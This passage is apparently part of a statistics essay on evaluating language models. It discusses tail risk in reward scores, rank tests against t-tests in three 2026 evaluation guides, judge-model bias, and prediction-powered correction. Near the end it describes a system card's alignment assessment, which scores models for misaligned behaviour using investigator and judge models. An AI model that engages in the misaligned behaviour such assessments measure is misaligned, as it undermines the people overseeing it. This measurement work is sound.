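Expected shortfall and second-order dominance depend on the distances between very low scores, and reward models provide little information about these distances. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer the better response 99.3% of the time if the rewards differ by 5, and 99.995% of the time if they differ by 10. In a thousand comparisons, they would prefer the worse response about seven times in the first case and probably never in the second. The training data can therefore hardly determine whether a terrible response deserves −5 or −10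 unless they include a great many comparisons involving such responses, or comparisons between them and others nearly as bad. Very low rewards also may not indicate harm, since Pant's base model received them for empty or irrelevant answers.

A judge with a fixed lowest score has the opposite problem. If the scale stopped at 0, C's failures would score 0 instead of −10. C's mean would be 0.57, higher than A's, and its expected shortfall for the worst 5% would be 0, against 0.025 for A. The failures would be just as harmful, but the mean and expected shortfall would barely reflect them. The share of responses at the bottom of the scale would still be 5%.

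Analysts can also compress the tail themselves by rescaling the scores. Nitsure and colleagues scored toxicity as the negative logarithm of a classifier's probability that the text is toxic. On this scale, the step from a probability of 1 to 0.5 is as large as the step from 0.01 to 0.005, so differences among very toxic texts count for little. Such a rescaling doesn't affect first-order dominance, but it can change second-order dominance.

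If human judgements are available, a team can check directly whether the reward scores agree with them at the low end of the scale. A good overall correlation is not enough, because it could come entirely from ordinary responses. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) examines how disagreement between human and machine toxicity scores affects the effort needed to control the tail.

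A plain failure rate assumes much less about the scale. The judge only has to place responses on the correct side of one threshold, and any increasing rescaling leaves the rate unchanged if the threshold is rescaled too. A failure rate is the better choice when the harm is yes-or-no, such as whether a response contains usable instructions for a weapon, or when nobody has checked what the lowest scores mean. Expected shortfall is worth adding when severity varies and the scale measures it reliably, because two runs with the same failure rate can differ greatly in how severe their failures are. Separate failure rates for a few severity levels, fixed in advance, give much of the same information without assuming that the levels are equally spaced.

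Rare failures still require an accurate judge. If 0.1% of responses are harmful and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, about ten in every eleven flagged responses are false alarms. People could remove these by reviewing the flagged responses, and with 3,000 responses there would be only about 33 to read. Missed failures are harder to find. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, finding none in n responses gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/(0.8n), or 3.75/n.

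## What do current guides to model evaluation recommend, and do their reasons hold?

Several software packages for evaluating language models now select a statistical test automatically. Three guides from 2026 accompany such packages, and each recommends a rank test for at least some numeric scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a package for evaluations with fewer than 100 test items. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) sets a reporting standard for models that write software. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes a system for evaluations with up to millions of examples.

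| Package | Test for numeric scores | Interval reported beside it |
|---|---|---|
| evalstats | signed-rank test for paired scores | difference in means |
| SafeLLM4SE | Mann–Whitney test for independent scores, signed-rank test for paired ones | difference in means by default |
| Spark-LLM-Eval | paired t-test, or signed-rank test if the data look non-normal | each model's average score |

All three packages can therefore print a p-value from a rank test next to an estimate of a mean, although the test and the estimate are about different quantities.

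### Ranks for small paired samples

To choose a default test, Arawjo simulated 14 distributions of continuous scores between 0 and 1 and 13 distributions of scores on a five-point scale. Some were skewed, some had two peaks, and some had many scores at the ends of the scale. Each simulated evaluation had between 20 and 100 items, and Arawjo ran 300 comparisons for each combination of settings. Arawjo also ran comparisons on real benchmark results.

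| Scores | Test | False rejection rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, continuous | signed-rank | 4.8% | 53.7% |
| Simulated, continuous | paired t | 4.9% | 54.2% |
| Simulated, five-point | signed-rank | 4.1% | 47.2% |
| Simulated, five-point | paired t | 4.7% | 49.2% |
| Real, continuous | signed-rank | 4.6% | 69.6% |
| Real, continuous | paired t | 4.7% | 72.9% |

(For continuous simulated scores, the worst single combination reached 9.7% with both tests. With hundreds of combinations and only 300 comparisons in each, chance alone could produce a maximum that high.)

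The t-test had slightly more power in every case, but Arawjo recommends the signed-rank test because it is a little more conservative in small samples, makes no parametric assumptions and is familiar to researchers. Here, the signed-rank test lowers the false-positive rate by at most 0.6 percentage points and reduces power by up to 3.3 points. The lack of parametric assumptions is a weaker reason than it seems, because the test can support a claim about the mean or median difference only if the differences are distributed symmetrically.

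The simulations could not reveal this weakness. As Arawjo describes them, both models' scores have the same distribution when there is no effect, and an effect shifts one model's distribution. For the real scores, Arawjo created cases without an effect by randomly swapping the two models' scores on each item. When there is no effect, both procedures produce differences that are symmetric about zero, as the signed-rank test requires. The error rates therefore don't show what happens when a recipe changes the spread or shape of the scores but not their mean.

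In the earlier example where run B gains a few points on 80 of 100 prompts and loses 40 points on the other 20, the signed-rank test favours B. An ordinary 95% interval for the mean difference runs from −7.6 to −0.4, which favours run A, so a package that printed both would give conflicting results.

Arawjo rejected the signed-rank test for pass–fail scores partly because it disagreed with the accompanying interval about three times as often as the alternative did. The same argument favours the paired t-test for numeric scores. Arawjo also reports means rather than medians because means capture "tailed behavior that medians mask". That is a good reason not to pair means with a test that uses only the ranks of the values in the tail.

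### Does non-normality justify ranks?

Spark-LLM-Eval can run a Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether data could have come from a normal distribution. For continuous scores that fail the check, Mitra recommends the signed-rank test at any sample size.

But the t-test requires only the average difference, not the individual scores, to be approximately normal, and averaging usually achieves this. The skewness of an average of n independent differences is the skewness of a single difference divided by √n. If single differences have a skewness of 3, their average over 10,000 prompts has a skewness of 0.03. Mitra also says that the t-test's assumption holds in large samples, but the selection rule doesn't reflect this.

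A normality check becomes more sensitive to small departures from normality as the sample grows, so it is most likely to rule out the t-test when the t-test depends least on normality. If a team interested in the mean chose its test this way, it would get the false rejections that *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* found with skewed differences.

Skewness matters in small samples. In Mitra's simulation of a skewed distribution, a t-based 95% interval contained the true mean 88.7% of the time with 50 scores and 94.2% with 1,000. A bootstrap interval corrected for bias and skewness did so 94.3% of the time with 50 scores. This correction improves the estimate of the mean, whereas a rank test targets a different quantity.

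Mitra checked the significance tests on 10,000 comparisons of models with identical outputs, and the tests' false rejection rates were between 4.9% and 5.1%. Like Arawjo's simulations, this check covers only the case where the models don't differ.

### Means with a rank test beside them

Ortin's standard calls for a mean, a standard deviation and a 95% confidence interval, and allows the median when scores are clearly skewed or contain strong outliers. Using the median is reasonable for a team that wants to describe typical performance, but if the skew comes from rare, very bad responses, it leaves them out of the summary.

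For independent samples, Ortin prescribes the Mann–Whitney test because it doesn't require normally distributed scores. The protocol also includes a bootstrap interval for the difference in means, which doesn't require normal scores either, so this is no reason to prefer ranks. The third part of the protocol is an effect size called Cliff's δ, which is θ on another scale:

δ = 2θ − 1.

The effect size δ matches the Mann–Whitney test but not the interval. Run C from the previous section, which fails badly on 5% of its responses, has a δ of 0.13 against run A. With 300 responses per run, a report that followed the protocol would typically contain a significant test result in C's favour and an interval for the difference in means of about −0.70 to −0.16, which favours A.

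The conventional labels for δ can also hide failures. Ortin gives 0.147 as the threshold for a small effect, but warns that these thresholds are only general guidelines. Suppose run B has the same distribution as run A, except that a share f of its responses fail and score below everything from A. The failed responses lose every comparison with A's responses, and the rest win half of theirs, so θ = (1 − f)/2 and δ = −f. B could therefore fail on 14% of its responses and the effect would still be below the threshold for small.

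Ortin's sampling rule can also make the Mann–Whitney test reject too rarely, which happens when the larger sample comes from the wider distribution. The protocol runs each model until its confidence interval is narrow enough, so a more variable model gets more runs. In Ortin's example, two models repeatedly attempted the 164 programming problems of the HumanEval benchmark. A Gemini model, whose success rate had a standard deviation of 0.011 across runs, stopped at the minimum of 30 runs, while a Qwen model with a standard deviation of 0.020 needed 67. If the success rates were normally distributed, Grendár's formula would give a false rejection rate of about 3% here. If the standard deviations differed by a factor of three, the sample sizes would be about 30 and 270, and the rate would fall to about 0.2%.

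This doesn't affect the conclusion of the example, because every Gemini run scored higher than every Qwen run. The mean difference was 11.0 percentage points, with an interval from 10.3 to 11.6. Ortin claims only that Gemini performs better under the evaluated conditions. This is appropriate because the interval covers variation between repeated runs on the same 164 problems, but not the variation that would come from choosing different problems.

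For paired scores, Ortin recommends the signed-rank test only if the differences are suitably symmetric. This condition is right, but the selection rules of evalstats and Spark-LLM-Eval omit it.

### Standard errors and bootstrap intervals

A team can also avoid ranks. Miller (2024), in *Adding error bars to evals*, advised evaluators to report standard errors for mean scores, account for groups of related questions, and compare two models through their differences on individual questions. Arawjo objects that such guidance relies on normal approximations, which are unrealistic for small test sets. Simulations in the same paper show where the objection holds, and the table gives the share of their 95% intervals that contained the true value, averaged over many distributions.

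| Estimate | Interval | 15 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's pass rate | normal approximation | 69.1% | 91.3% |
| One model's pass rate | Wilson | 95.6% | 94.6% |
| Paired difference in pass rates | percentile bootstrap | 62.9% | 88.6% |
| Paired difference in continuous scores | t-based | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Paired difference in continuous scores | percentile bootstrap | 91.7% | 94.5% |

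The normal approximation is poor for pass rates in small samples, and Ortin and Mitra both use the Wilson interval instead. For differences in continuous scores, an interval based on the mean and its standard error works well even with 15 items if it uses the t distribution. Miller's advice therefore holds for the comparison that matters most to a team with numeric rewards.

The table also helps settle a disagreement about the bootstrap. Ortin and Mitra recommend it, while Arawjo strongly advises against it below 100 items. The warning is justified for pass rates, but for differences in continuous scores, the shortfall is about three percentage points with 15 items and almost disappears by 100.

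Arawjo agrees with Miller about comparing models item by item. The advice about groups of related questions is harder to follow with current software. Mitra acknowledges that the tests in Spark-LLM-Eval assume independent examples and that the package has none for clustered data yet.

### What reinforcement learning contributed

Reinforcement learning researchers had similar problems earlier, because many papers compared algorithms using only a few training runs per task. Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Deep reinforcement learning at the edge of the statistical precipice*, recommended bootstrap intervals and several ways to summarize scores. The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. A score profile plots the share of scores above each threshold. The probability of improvement is θ, calculated for each of M tasks and then averaged:

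(θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_M) / M.

Calculating θ within each task avoids comparing scores from different tasks, just as taking B's share of wins within each prompt and then averaging avoids comparing scores from different prompts.

The interquartile mean is less useful for safety. If an analyst applies it to individual responses, run C scores 0.57 and run A scores 0.50. C scores higher because all of its failures are in the lowest quarter of its responses, which the calculation discards but a score profile would show.

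The 2026 guides follow Agarwal and colleagues more closely on reporting intervals than on which summaries to use. Ortin cites their work for interval estimates but makes the ordinary mean the default. Ortin also recommends plots of the cumulative distribution, which contain the same information as a score profile. The probability of improvement appears only indirectly, through Cliff's δ.

### False positives from raw judge scores

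Even a perfect test of judge scores can give the wrong answer about the responses if the judge is biased. Suppose human raters would give two runs the same distribution of scores, with a standard deviation of 1. A judge model adds 0.2 to every score from run B, perhaps because B writes longer answers, and also makes random errors. If those errors have a standard deviation of 1, the judge's scores correlate at 0.71 with the human scores within each run, and a test on 300 responses per run will show a significant difference 41% of the time. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation rises to 0.96 and the rate of significant results to 65%, because less noise makes the same bias easier to detect.

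Arawjo found this pattern in simulations. For scores on a five-point scale, the false-positive rate peaked when common measures of agreement between the judge and humans were between 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to 5% only when they were above 0.99. For pass–fail scores, higher agreement reduced the false-positive rate, but the rate could still be about 37% at a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81.

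A real example used 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters gave the topics nearly equal scores (p = 0.47). Arawjo averaged the scores of six judge models, which rated one topic 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 points too low. The Kruskal–Wallis test, which extends the Mann–Whitney test to more than two groups, gave p = 0.0002 for the judges' scores, and three of the six pairwise Mann–Whitney tests were also significant. Agreement between the judges and the raters on a labelled sample was 0.66, which researchers conventionally call substantial.

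The tests correctly detect that the judges' scores differ between topics, so these results are false positives only if they are taken as claims about the quality of the essays. Similarly, a team needs to correct for a reward model's bias if it claims that a recipe made responses safer, but not if it reports only that the recipe raised that particular model's score.

Bias can also hide an improvement. Arawjo constructed an example in which a new system prompt made feedback shorter and better, but the judge was biased towards longer text. The true gain was 1.5 points on a 25-point scale, yet the judge's average score over 60 items changed by only −0.08. A correction based on 15 human labels per condition gave an estimate of +1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

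The correction, called prediction-powered inference, uses human labels for a random sample of the responses. In the simplest version, the analyst takes the average judge score over all responses and adds the average of human score minus judge score in the labelled sample. The confidence interval includes the uncertainty in both averages. Arawjo's version also gives a less accurate judge less weight. On the essays, it gave a p-value of 0.31 and found a significant difference in 5% of 300 repetitions with different labelled samples.

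Arawjo also corrected the Mann–Whitney test in this way, by restating its hypothesis in terms of θ. The correction removes the judge's bias from the estimate, but the test still doesn't compare medians.

The correction makes a large set of judge scores much less informative than it looks. If the squared correlation between judge and human scores is ρ², then L labelled responses out of N are worth about

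L / (1 − ρ²(1 − L/N))

human labels. With 300 responses, 30 labels and a ρ² of 0.4, this comes to 47. The standard error is then about 2.5 times what it would be with human labels for all 300 responses. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition and a ρ² of at least 0.4. The labelled responses must be a random sample, and the team must not have used them to tune the judge.

### What papers and system cards report

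Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. When papers do report a test or an interval, it isn't always about the same quantity as the numbers beside it.

Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026), in *TailNLG*, tested how well language models turn database entries about rare and well-known entities into sentences. To compare each model's scores on two sets of inputs, they ran the Mann–Whitney test ten times on random samples of 500 predictions and averaged the results. Their tables mark significance with asterisks on mean scores, but the test assesses θ, so an asterisk doesn't show that the means differ. They cite Fagerland and Sandvik for the test, whose simulations show that it can mislead when read as a comparison of means or medians.

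Because the sample size is fixed, each asterisk also shows that the estimate of θ passed a rough threshold. If each group supplies 500 independent predictions, a result is significant only if the estimate is above about 0.54 or below about 0.46. If Draetta and colleagues averaged the p-values, the thresholds are nearer 0.55 and 0.45. An estimate of θ from all the predictions, with an interval, would have given readers this information directly.

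The distinction matters most for perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to the model. One Gemma model's mean perplexity for Italian was 425 with rare entities and 1,068 with well-known ones, and the table marks the difference as significant. A few extreme values can dominate mean perplexity, and a rank test can't show whether that happened here.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum fit their method to their target more closely in the audit of provider-specific censorship described earlier. They used a bootstrap to estimate how far a model's median deviation from other models exceeded the comparable figure for those models. On 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics, the version of DeepSeek-R1 on the developer's own website deviated, but the same model on Amazon's servers did not. Because the target is a median, the Amazon result describes only the typical question. A model could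 censor its answers to 40% of the questions and still have a median deviation of zero.

In another experiment, Arbabi and Kerschbaum fine-tuned a model on data in which 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the responses came from DeepSeek-R1. They plotted mean judge scores, although they had called means inappropriate for such scales. The mean deviation rose with the share of DeepSeek responses, a gradual change of the kind that a median on a short scale can miss.

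Developers' safety reports tend to use means. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, one part of the alignment assessment uses about 1,450 scenarios, each run twice per model. An investigator model probes the model being tested in each scenario, and a judge model scores the transcript on several dozen kinds of behaviour. The figures show the mean score for each model with a 95% interval.

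The mean is a sensible choice here. Many of the behaviours can't plausibly occur in most scenarios, so the median would probably be the lowest possible score for every model. But a mean combines how often a behaviour occurs with how severe it is. Raising the scores of 1% of transcripts by 9 points changes the mean as much as raising those of 9% by 1 point. The card accordingly describes lower numbers as a lower "rate or severity". Separately reporting the share of transcripts that score above a fixed severity would distinguish the two cases.

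Intervals for individual means are also an indirect way to compare models. Two 95% intervals of equal width overlap until the means differ by 3.9 times the standard error of each mean, but for independent samples a difference of 2.8 times that standard error is already significant. Because all the models get the same scenarios, an even smaller difference would probably be significant if they were compared scenario by scenario.

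Anthropic cautions that the absolute scores are hard to interpret and are mainly useful for comparing models. The card omits comparisons with Mythos 5 because the investigator model had changed, so the earlier results weren't comparable. A judge can still be biased towards one model's style, and an interval based on the judge's scores doesn't include that uncertainty.

Verbal summaries leave out even more. In a later system card, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 "a slight regression" on overall misaligned behaviour. "Slight" describes the size of the change, but readers also need an interval for the difference to judge whether it could be due to chance.
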